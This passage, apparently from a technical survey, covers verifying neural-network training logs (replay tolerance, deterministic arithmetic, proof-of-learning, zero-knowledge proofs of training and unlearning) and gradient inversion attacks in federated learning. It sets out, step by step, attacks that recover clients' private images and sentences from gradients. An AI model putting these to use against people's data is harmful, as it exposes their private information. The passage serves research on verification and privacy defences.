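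A tolerance equal to the largest error in a few tests may also be too strict for a long log, because every step has to pass. Training on MNIST for 20 passes in batches of 100 takes 12,000 steps. If each honest step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the tolerance, independently of the others, only about 30% of honest logs would pass. The verifier therefore needs to add a safety margin, which also allows a forger larger errors.

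A positive tolerance creates another risk, even when every batch in the log is genuine. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that a trainer could make a small unauthorised change at each step and let the changes add up. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 10,000 changes in the same direction could move the parameters by 0.01, although every step would pass. The paper therefore requires an exact match.

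A verifier can reduce the problem by asking which GPU and software the trainer used and measuring the noise on the same equipment. A tight tolerance is then fair to honest trainers, and in deterministic mode it can be zero. If the equipment is no longer available, the verifier must still choose between rejecting honest logs and accepting forged ones.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

One way to avoid accepting mismatch is to make different GPUs produce the same results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, began by showing how much the results can differ. They trained the same image network on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

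In their method, the trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. GPUs disagree only in the last few digits of the 64-bit results, so rounding usually removes the disagreement. Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's GPU computes 0.2499 and the auditor's computes 0.2501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, so that the auditor can round down too and get 0.2.

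The auditor must not copy every rounding decision the trainer made. Suppose both round to one decimal place, and the trainer's result is 0.2001 while the auditor's is 0.1999. Both results round to 0.2, but the trainer rounded down, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 0.1. The trainer therefore marks results this close to a rounded value, so that the auditor ignores the trainer's rounding direction for them.

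Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of the three GPU types. They trained a 23-million-parameter image network, ResNet-50, from scratch and fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter language model, GPT-2. The auditor's parameters matched the trainer's exactly throughout. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

Storage is the larger burden. The compressed rounding record for ResNet-50 takes 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 TB over the 100 passes through the data. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, so almost all of the record is unnecessary, but the trainer can't predict which parts will be needed. A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could choose the rounding direction for those few numbers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer choose between slightly different models,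 but not insert a chosen behaviour. They leave training on many GPUs at once to future work.

### Reproducible training of large models

Developers can also design the arithmetic so that there are no differences to record. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs operations in the same order on all hardware, and Gensyn used it to train the 1.61-billion-parameter OPEN-1B. To match Apple's GPUs, the library replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every device. It computes each random number from the seed and a position in a sequence, so the number doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work. Each batch also has to contain the same text in the same order, regardless of how many GPUs are used.

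The OPEN-1B run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. An ordinary PyTorch version of the same model trained 5.2 times as fast on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as fast on eight. To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which reduced quality. The model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the ordinary version, which used 16-bit numbers.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes sums reproducible without fixing the order of addition. It is designed for training with 4-bit numbers, whose products are all whole multiples of a small unit. GPUs add these products in a 32-bit format that holds 24 significant binary digits. If the products' absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding, so every order gives the same answer. This was true of 99.2% of the results in a test on web text. The program checks a quick upper bound on the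 total of the absolute values and exactly recalculates any result it can't certify.

With this method, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical parameters. With the manufacturers' own routines, the losses differed from the first step, usually by about 1% and sometimes by 13% to 20%.

Some developers want only to get the same result when they repeat a training run on the same equipment, which also helps them find bugs. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic routines for training its models "with minimal performance overhead". *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow the attention calculation by up to 37.9%. An auditor of such a run would still need matching hardware and software.

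Xia and colleagues worked under the same restriction. They fine-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. They replayed 2,100 steps bit for bit on matching equipment. The table compares the four tests of exact replay.

| Work | Model tested | Where replay gives identical results | Extra training time |
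|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 and 117 million parameters | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% |
| *OPEN-1B* | 1.61 billion | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion, 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–61% on larger inputs |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion, LoRA only | Same type of GPU and software | 13–50% at 7 billion |

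The percentages have different baselines. For example, Rhyner and colleagues compare their method with ordinary 4-bit training, which is already fast. On larger inputs, their exact version took no longer than ordinary 16-bit training.

All these methods require the trainer to prepare before training starts. Hawkeye could help with some runs where the trainer didn't. It lets an auditor reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, without changing how the trainer works, provided the auditor knows which GPU the trainer used. Badash and colleagues tested it on three generations of NVIDIA GPU and matched every result. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but they did not replay a complete training step.

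### From small models to large ones

The largest model in the forging experiments of Suliman and colleagues has 5.7 million parameters, and OPEN-1B has about 280 times as many. Their finding that noise doesn't grow with model size comes from four quite different models, so it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. If every parameter had the same typical error, the distance between two checkpoints would grow with the square root of the number of parameters, making it about 17 times as large for OPEN-1B as for the 5.7-million-parameter model.

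Large-model training also favours a forger who wants to hide one document. It uses low-precision arithmetic and spreads each sum over many GPUs, both of which can add noise. The batches are large too. Each main-phase step of OPEN-1B used about 4.7 million tokens (1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens), so replacing one passage changes less than a thousandth of the batch. If the trainer used the document only once, the forger has only one step to match.

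Other conditions might help the verifier. Large language models, for example, usually train with optimisers such as AdamW, which scales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients. A small mismatch in a parameter whose gradients are usually tiny can then change the checkpoint by a comparatively large amount. The simple formula for the forging error doesn't apply here, and the small-model experiments don't show whether noise or forging errors would grow more.

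Exact replay avoids this uncertainty, but only if the checkpoints store enough digits. Suppose that LeNet-5's parameters are all near 0.05 and the log stores them in bfloat16, where neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.01, the batch size is 1,000, and a forger swaps one example for another whose gradient is 0.01 away. If the change is spread evenly over the parameters, there is about a 90% chance that every stored number stays the same, in which case the forgery would pass even with zero tolerance. In mixed-precision training, the software normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters, so a verifier should ask for that copy.

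## How much leaks from federated learning in practice

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker saw the exact gradient of one batch and knew the model the client had used to compute it. Real clients often take several local steps, compress their updates or add noise to them, which makes attacks harder. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested attacks under such conditions and called gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Guo and colleagues (2025) were almost as sceptical. The sceptics' strongest results concern a passive server that reconstructs images by gradient matching. Three papers from 2026 report attacks that succeed where earlier ones had failed, but they assume different attackers.

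### Several local steps

A FedAvg server receives only the net change in a client's parameters after several steps. In the two-parameter model, suppose a client takes two steps on x = 2 with right answer 1. The first gradient is (2, 1) and the second, at the changed parameters, is (1, 0.5). Dividing the net change by the learning rate gives (3, 1.5), up to sign. Treating this total as a single gradient would give the correct input, x = 2, but a right answer of 0.5 instead of 1. If the second step used x = 1 with right answer 4 instead, the total would be (−1.3, −2.3), and the same calculation would give x ≈ 0.57, which matches neither input.

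Du and colleagues measured this effect on small photographs. The client had four images from CIFAR-10 or eight from CIFAR-100, and trained on all of them at every step. The table gives LPIPS scores, where a lower score means a closer likeness. Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixel search | CIFAR-10, with generator | CIFAR-100, pixel search | CIFAR-100, with generator |
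|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Clients more often split their data into smaller batches. With this split, the pixel search's score crossed the 0.1 threshold at three batches on CIFAR-10 and at six on CIFAR-100. Knowing the batch size hardly helped the attacker. With ten batches on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.143 when the attacker knew it and 0.145 otherwise. A client with thousands of examples would take far more than ten steps.

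Guo and colleagues gave the server more help. In one test, it had the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and used them to simulate the local training during its search. PSNR still never exceeded 15.2 dB. When the server instead treated the whole update as one gradient, PSNR stayed between 10.5 and 11.6 dB. With the simulation, PSNR was about 12 dB for batches of one image, which mean more steps per pass, and about 15 dB for batches of 16. Going from one pass to five made little difference.

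Local steps complicate the attack only to the extent that they move the model. If the learning rate is very small, the parameters barely change between steps, so the net update is close to a multiple of the gradient of all the client's data at the starting model. The attacker's task is then similar to reconstructing one large batch from its gradient.

### Larger batches, trained models and compressed updates

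Du and colleagues also ran four attacks on single gradients from a ResNet-18, with batches of 1 to 100 images that were 32 to 512 pixels wide. The attacks worked well only on images less than 64 pixels wide in batches of fewer than 30. Thirty colour images of that width have about 370,000 pixel values, while the gradient has about 11 million entries, one per parameter, so the attacks failed even when the gradient had far more entries than there were pixel values to recover.

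Training also made the data harder to recover. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks throughout 100 rounds of training and concluded that gradient inversion works only in the early stages. For one network, VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the greater similarity of gradients in a trained model. Du and colleagues instead find that the gradient changes more abruptly when the image changes slightly, so a search is more likely to get stuck. A forger has more substitutes to choose from when gradients are similar, but a gradient that changes abruptly may still determine the image.

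Compressing updates saves bandwidth and also removes information. With 100 clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues reduced each gradient entry to 2 bits, which stopped the attacks they tried and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. They reported that most of the other methods also worked, but counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, which few developers would tolerate.

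Clipping, which shortens gradients that exceed a set length, had almost no effect on the attacks. Shortening a whole gradient multiplies every entry by the same number, so its direction and the ratio of a weight gradient to a bias gradient stay the same.

### Why attack results can mislead

Some of these failures come from the search, not from a lack of information in the gradient. When Du and colleagues matched the full gradient of GoogleNet, an image network, the LPIPS score was 0.205. Matching only the gradient of one block, with 2.3% of the parameters, improved the score to 0.088, although the full gradient includes that block's gradient.

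A convincing picture can also be misleading, because it may reveal nothing about the client's photograph. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise in an attack that searches an image generator's latent codes. The attack still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object, because it had been given the label. Such pictures reflect what the generator learned about the class.

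The importance of an error also depends on what the client wants to hide. Du and colleagues reconstructed the outlines of clocks and the backgrounds of signs, but not the times or the text. Yin and colleagues' best reconstructions of larger photographs had an LPIPS score of 0.484, yet they could often use their attack to pick the right photograph out of a large collection. LPIPS scores for images of different sizes aren't directly comparable, but we clearly can't use a fixed cutoff to decide whether a picture identifies someone.

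### Large batches without a new architecture

Both groups accept that active servers can recover much more, but argue that clients would notice the changes. Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a single batch by inserting a layer of 1,000 specially designed units at the front of a network, which a client would probably notice.

The attacker in *ARES* is an active server that changes only the weights and biases. It uses a fully connected layer that the network already has, usually after several convolutional layers. The attack by Gong and colleagues has four steps:

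1. Give the first convolutional layer random weights, and set the later ones to pass their inputs on unchanged.
2. Give every unit in the fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, so that each image is likely to fall into its own slice.
3. Use the client's gradient to separate the images and divide. This gives each image's activations, which are the numbers that entered the fully connected layer.
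4. Find an image that would produce those activations.

In the last step, the attacker describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. Most natural images need only a few strong patterns. The attacker looks for the list of pattern strengths, α, that minimises

Σ|α| + ‖observed activations − activations predicted from α‖

The first term favours lists with many zeros, which makes up for having fewer activations than pixels.

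On five image datasets, the average PSNR was above 90 dB for batches of 32 and between 33 and 42 dB for batches of 256. An older active attack reached at most 15 dB on batches of 256. At 40 dB, the typical pixel error is 1% of the brightness range. But a high average can include many poorly reconstructed images. A batch with a third of its images at 100 dB and the rest at 12 dB would average about 41 dB.

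The networks had only four layers, and the ImageNet photographs had about 15,000 pixel values, roughly a tenth of the usual number. Gong and colleagues also attacked FedAvg by assuming that the model's weights moved in a straight line during local training. On a convolutional network with a local batch size of 8, they report about twice the PSNR of the older attack.

*ARES* shows that keeping the architecture fixed is not enough protection. This is consistent with the finding that passive image attacks are weak. A client could notice the identical weights, though an ordinary phone user would not check for them.

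### Low-rank fine-tuning of vision transformers

Clients who fine-tune a large model often use LoRA, which adds two thin trainable matrices for each large weight matrix. For a 384-by-384 matrix and a rank of 16, the client sends a gradient of 12,288 numbers instead of 147,456. Guo and colleagues attacked LoRA updates from vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches. The attack recovered small images fairly well but failed on large photographs.

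*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks often put image patches in the wrong places. Position embeddings, which encode where each patch belongs, are normally frozen, so their gradients never reach the server. An image with jumbled patches can then have nearly the same gradient as the real one.

In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server adds trainable position embeddings to every transformer block except the first. Each embedding's gradient depends on one position in the image, which helps the server put the patches in order. The server also has an image generator trained on similar pictures and sees each client's update separately. They call this server honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol once training starts. But it has more power than an ordinary passive server because it chose an architecture that leaks more.

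| Client's data | PSNR without added embeddings | PSNR with them |
|---|---|---|
| One small photograph (CIFAR-10) | 15.8 dB | 25.9 dB |
| Four small photographs | 12.1 dB | 21.0 dB |
| One face (CelebA) | 11.7 dB | 19.5 dB |
| One car | 9.0 dB | 20.8 dB |
| 16 small photographs, 2 to 8 local steps | 10.8–11.0 dB | 13.1–13.6 dB |

Both columns use the same type of generator, so the improvement comes from the added gradients. The attack also worked at rank 16, which means sending fewer numbers isn't a reliable defence. However, the last row supports the sceptics, since the attack produced only poor reconstructions after several local steps.

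The transformers in this attack were pre-trained on a large photograph collection before the clients fine-tuned them. The protection that training provides therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to a pre-trained model learning a new task.

### One client reading another's sentences

In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, described an attacker who is simply another client. This attacker follows the protocol and controls nothing except its own contribution. It receives the shared model before and after a round, works out the average gradient, and removes its own part:

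others' average = (c × overall average − own gradient) ÷ (c − 1)

where c is the number of clients. The attack on this average then has four stages:

1. List the tokens in the other clients' texts. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only those tokens have a nonzero gradient in the input embeddings.
2. Build candidate sentences. The output layer's gradient for each token contains traces of the text that came before it, and the attacker combines these with a preference for fluent text.
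3. Compute each candidate's own gradient, and accept the candidate only if the contributions of several of its tokens appear in the average at about the same strength.
4. Subtract the accepted sentences' gradients and start again.

In one test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, four other clients contributed 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of them exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 in later passes, and accepted no false ones. The span test in DAGER stops working once the number of tokens in a batch reaches the model's embedding dimension, which is 768 here, and this batch had 2,048. In batches of the same size, the attacker recovered 123 of 128 texts from emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers.

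Recovery fell as the total number of sentences grew, whether they came from more clients or from larger batches. With 512 very short sentences, the attacker recovered 43% when 64 clients had 8 each, and 41% when 4 clients had 128 each. With the largest batches, recovery approached zero.

Longer texts also caused false results. With emails of up to 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the accepted texts were exactly right, although the abstract claims 100% precision. The full method needs a language model whose blocks compute the attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. On GPT-2, which computes them in sequence, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were correct.

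The comparison with DAGER exaggerates the improvement. DAGER recovered no sentences exactly in any test, partly because it cannot recover the last token of a text in this kind of training. A reconstruction missing only that token counted as a failure.

Shrikanth and colleagues call their setting FedAvg, but their main formula assumes that each client sends one gradient computed at the shared model. They also report that recovery did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This might be because the learning rates were small, so the model moved little between steps. Image attacks have not held up as well under local training, so the sceptics' results don't necessarily apply to text.

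### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every gradient entry. One client adds it and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have the entries 2, −1 and 4:

- The first and second clients share 10, so the first adds 10 and the second subtracts it.
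- The first and third share −7, so the first adds −7 and the third subtracts it.
- The second and third share 5, so the second adds 5 and the third subtracts it.

The clients send 5, −6 and 6 instead of their real entries, 2, −1 and 4. Both sets add up to 5. Real systems use much larger random numbers and add a further mask to cope with clients that drop out.

A passive server receives something like the gradient of one very large batch. With ten clients and 64 examples each, that gradient mixes 640 examples. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, conclude that this generally protects clients from passive servers but not from malicious ones. A malicious server can send different models to different clients, so that only one client returns a nonzero gradient for certain parameters. The sum then reveals that client's gradient values for those parameters.

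Gong and colleagues did something similar with ten clients, giving each one a different set of working filters. They reconstructed images from a combined batch of 640 with an average PSNR of about 52 dB. Clients could detect this by checking whether they had all received the same model.

Secure aggregation does not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because that attack needs only the average. Aggregation protects against it only by mixing many sentences together, so the protection is much weaker with a few hospitals than with thousands of phones.

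### Differential privacy clips and adds noise

Differential privacy limits how much one example can change the probability of any result. For two datasets that differ in one example, training with the first may produce a given set of outcomes with a probability of at most

e^ε × (probability with the second) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. At ε = 10, it is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

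The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

new parameters = old parameters − (learning rate ÷ B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

Here B is the batch size and C is the maximum length allowed for any one example's gradient. The noise is a separate random number for each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × C. Clipping limits each example's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget ε.

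In the two-parameter model, the gradients (2, 1) and (−3, −3) become about (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.71, −0.71) when C is 1. Their sum is (0.19, −0.26). With σ = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, which is much larger than either entry of the sum. In a batch of 1,000, the same noise changes each entry of the average by only about 0.001, which is why private training works better with large batches.

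The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Noise that clients add before sending their updates protects them from the server, while noise that a trusted server adds after combining the updates protects them only from each other and from people who later use the model.

Badiya and colleagues found that noise weakened their attack much more than clipping did. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. On single photographs, the attack scored 0.79 without a defence and 0.77 with clipping. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the score to 0.31. Ten times as much noise reduced it to 0.03, but also reduced the model's accuracy.

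At ε = 10, Gong and colleagues still reconstructed images at about 20 dB, and lowering ε further caused a large drop in training accuracy. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried, while clipping made no difference. Their result is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because very light noise had also stopped DAGER completely until *TIGER* replaced its strict test with a search that tolerated errors. Even under noise, an attacker may not need to know the exact batch size. Bouros and Liavas found that a moderate overestimate usually did not make reconstructions worse, although they scored only the best ones.

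Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, derive how added noise affects both training and privacy. For bowl-shaped losses and a fixed learning rate, their bound on the lasting increase in loss grows with the square of the noise, while the guaranteed distance between the real data and data that exactly match the noisy gradient grows only in proportion to the noise. Their formula for the increase in loss leaves out the number of parameters, even though every parameter receives noise, so it probably understates the increase for large models.

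The guaranteed distance also protects the image less than its size suggests, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match. If a model has a million parameters and the private image has 3,072 pixel values, the noise has a length of about 1,000 times its standard deviation. But small changes to the image can move the gradient in at most 3,072 independent directions, and the part of the noise in those directions has a length of only about 55 times the standard deviation. An attacker who looks for the image whose gradient is closest to the noisy one can ignore the rest of the noise.

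Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update still points partly in the useful direction. They report a better balance between privacy and accuracy against the attacks they tested. But the method can't provide differential privacy, because someone who guessed the whole batch could compute its gradient and check whether the noise was at right angles to it.

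### Ordinary and unusual examples

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the worst case, in which nothing else in the dataset resembles the example being protected. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) instead calculated the protection for individual examples by comparing the possible updates with and without each one. If other examples have similar gradients, random batches produce almost the same range of updates when that example is missing.

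Suppose 999 patients all have the clipped gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). The trainer draws batches of 100, with C = 1 and σ = 1. The worst-case bound gives all the patients the same guarantee, but the unusual patient is easier to detect. An attacker could detect almost nothing if one of the 999 were removed, because the remaining patients give the same averages. Including the unusual patient in a batch changes the average from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01), a shift of about 0.014. The noise in each entry is 0.01, so repeated steps could reveal that this patient took part.

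Thudi and colleagues proved that, on common image benchmarks, DP-SGD leaks much less about many examples than the worst-case bound allows. Examples with many near-equivalents benefit most, while unusual ones may get little more than the standard guarantee. Each example's protection depends on the rest of the dataset, so a hospital can't promise it to a patient before collecting the data. It also depends on the noise, without which an exact gradient may still determine an ordinary photograph.

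In 2021, Thudi and colleagues suggested that a training run that is easy to forge may reveal less about individual examples. Their later analysis supports this for noisy training, since an example with many near-equivalents is easier for a forger to replace in a log and harder to detect from the updates. Unusual examples are harder to replace and easier to detect, and the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tends to recover them first.

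## What recomputing gradients can prove about training

A verifier who exactly reproduces a training step learns that the logged batch leads from one checkpoint to the next. Whether that settles a dispute depends on what the trainer claimed.

### Four claims about a training run

| Claim | Effect of a collision |
|---|---|
| The trainer did the work of training this model | Almost none |
| The trainer used these data | The listed batch may not be the one the trainer used |
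| The trainer did not use those data | The listed batch may have replaced one that contained them |
| The trainer has unlearned an example | The owner may present the old run as a new one without the example |

A collision doesn't help a trainer fake the work, which would mean obtaining checkpoints without training. It only swaps one batch for another between checkpoints that already exist. The other three claims are about which data the trainer used, and a verifier who replays a step can't tell two colliding batches apart.

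To show that a picture wasn't used at any step, the verifier must also check that the log includes every step. For unlearning, the owner must also show that the released model came from the new run. Thudi and colleagues argued that checkpoints alone can't establish this if the owner can forge the log.

In an exact collision, both batches give the same model. A regulator who wants to know what the model can do may therefore not care which batch the trainer used, but an artist who objects to the copying of a picture does.

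### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* addresses the claim that someone did the work of training a model. A thief could steal the finished model and falsely claim to have trained it. The thief may know the final parameters, the settings and the whole dataset, but does not know the random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches.

The trainer's log contains the batches, the settings, a checkpoint every k steps, and a hash of each batch (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change).

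The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then carries out four checks:

1. Test whether the starting parameters look like random draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, ask for that model's log too.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each pass through the data, pick the few largest distances and recompute the k steps between those checkpoints.
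4. Accept the log if each result is within the tolerance.

The verifier picks the largest distances between consecutive checkpoints because honest training tends to produce small updates, while a thief who invents checkpoints may leave large jumps.

Suppose training takes 20 passes of 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the verifier recomputes one interval per pass. The verifier repeats only 10% of the training computation, but each pass uses the data in a new order, so a given example has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of appearing in at least one recomputed interval. The verifier would therefore have to see most of the dataset.

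A thief could try to run the training backwards from the final model. The trainer computes each gradient at known parameters, but the thief has to find earlier parameters from which a gradient step leads to the known ones. *Proof-of-Learning* argues that this takes at least as much computation as training. Later work found weaknesses in this early form of the scheme.

The scheme gives less protection against a dishonest owner, because the owner's checkpoints are real and show no suspicious jumps. If the owner forged one step in each of the 20 passes, the verifier would recompute at least one forged step about 88% of the time, but would notice only if the forging error exceeded the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates, which is far too loose to detect one replaced example in a large batch.

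The published hashes are a better defence. If an owner receives a complaint a year later and changes a batch, it will no longer match its published hash. To hide an example, the owner would have had to forge the log before publishing the hashes.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed the claims about data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof-of-training-data as a protocol for checking which data produced a model. The protocol must work even against a trainer who can use more computation for cheating than for training. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints.

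The data themselves determine the random choices. The trainer hashes every example and then hashes the results together:

seed = hash(hash of example 1, hash of example 2, …, a number the trainer picks)

The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. The extra number lets the trainer run several experiments on the same dataset. Changing a single bit of one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting parameters and the data order.

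This blocks the forgeries that Thudi and colleagues described. If an owner deletes an example from the dataset after training, the seed changes, and the starting parameters it gives don't match the first checkpoint. The owner also can't choose which examples share a batch. A trainer can't design data to produce a particular gradient either, because the trainer has to fix the data before knowing what parameters the model will have when it trains on them.

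A trainer who plans to cheat from the start can still get around the seed by computing it from the declared dataset and following the resulting order, but swapping a hidden example into a few batches. The starting parameters and the order are then correct, so the verifier can catch the swap only by recomputing one of the altered steps with a tight enough tolerance.

Recomputing every step would cost as much as training, so Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test for all the checkpoints. A language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this by

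memorisation = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

If the average loss on held-out texts stays at 3.2 while the loss on one training text falls from 3.2 to 3.0, that text's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. In honest runs, the average memorisation of each data segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it and then faded.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and simulated several kinds of fraud.

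| Fraud | Evidence available to the verifier |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the parameters, and no memorisation of the data before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints on a straight line between two models | No peak in memorisation where the log says training took place |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many texts with little or no rise in memorisation |
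| Secretly adding 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code | An unusually large change in the parameters, but normal memorisation |

The test for skipped data also gives an upper limit on how much the trainer skipped. The verifier measures the rise in memorisation for held-out texts and sets a cutoff that the lowest tenth fall below. If the trainer had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of the segment's texts would fall below that cutoff. If 5% do, the trainer skipped at most about half the segment, and if 0.5% do, at most about a twentieth. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training.

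The test can't find hidden data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to check. Hidden data change the parameters noticeably only if there are a lot of them. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts, so the trainer can't hash them in advance. The verifier has to see the data, code and parameters. Memorisation also seems to weaken near the end of training. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the method is provably secure.

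Memorisation tests also can't detect an exact collision, because both batches lead to the same checkpoint. The model's loss on the listed batch is therefore the same whichever batch the trainer used.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the trainer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which hide both but prevent the trainer from changing them later. The trainer then proves that a stated algorithm, run on the committed data, produces the committed model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) defined such proofs and built one for logistic regression.

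These proofs can cover every training step instead of a sample, and the verifier doesn't need to see the data or repeat the training. Existing systems use exact arithmetic instead of floating-point, so the verifier doesn't need a tolerance for rounding differences.

The main obstacle is computing time. In the logistic regression test, which used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the trainer needed about an hour for calculations that depended only on the data and up to 10 minutes for those that also involved the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system for deep networks, takes about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, the 3,900 steps in five passes through CIFAR-10 would take about 41 days.

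Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current methods. They instead prove how well a committed model performs on texts that the auditor picks after the commitment. Such a proof shows what the finished model does on those texts, regardless of its training data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove.

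Even a complete proof of training doesn't guarantee that retraining without an example changes the model much, as *zkUnlearner* explains. An owner who has to retrain this way can look for batches that leave out the example but have nearly the same gradients as the original batches, then train on them and prove every step. The proof is correct, but the new model is almost the same as the old one.

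Forging a proof takes more care than forging a log, because a proof links each step to the next, so errors carry forward. But the owner can choose later batches to correct earlier errors.

The proof also doesn't show where the committed data came from. The dataset could contain an edited copy of a disputed picture, or text written by another model that had trained on a disputed book. The starting parameters could also come from a model that had already learned from the disputed data, unless the statement fixes how the trainer chose them.

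### Proving that an example is gone

*zkUnlearner* tries to close this gap for unlearning. The owner retrains from scratch on the same committed dataset and multiplies the data by a hidden table of ones and zeros in every gradient calculation. Zeros can remove a whole example or only some of its features. Because the dataset stays fixed, the owner can't add new data during retraining.

Each new table keeps all the earlier zeros. For four examples, an earlier table of 1, 1, 0, 1 and a new one of 1, 0, 1, 1 combine into 1, 0, 0, 1. The third example therefore stays out, even though the new table has a 1 for it.

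The public randomness that picks the batches comes from a verifiable random function, which turns the owner's secret key and an input into a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check. The owner must register the key beforehand and must not be able to influence the input.

Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a gradient replica, another example with nearly the same gradient as the removed one. Honest retraining would use the replica anyway, so the owner has to prove, for each example in a batch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the removed example's gradient. If the removed example's gradient is (2, 1) and another example's is (2.01, 1), the distance is 0.01, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag the second example.

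*zkUnlearner* leaves open what the owner should do next. Removing the replica may violate the rights of the person who contributed it, and a malicious contributor could use such requests to get other people's data removed. The threshold is also hard to choose, because late in training so many gradients are close to zero that the test could flag much of the dataset.

The experiments measured single training steps on very small models, with batches of 50 examples:

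| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Proving a step of linear regression | 0.37 seconds |
| Proving a step of a small neural network | 0.94 seconds |
| Proving the test for replicas | 0.62 seconds |
| Checking any of these proofs | 0.2 seconds |
| One-time setup | 8.9 seconds |

The neural network has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, so it has about 40 parameters. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and proving 12,000 steps would take about three hours. LeNet-5 has about 1,500 times as many parameters.

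### Checking large training runs

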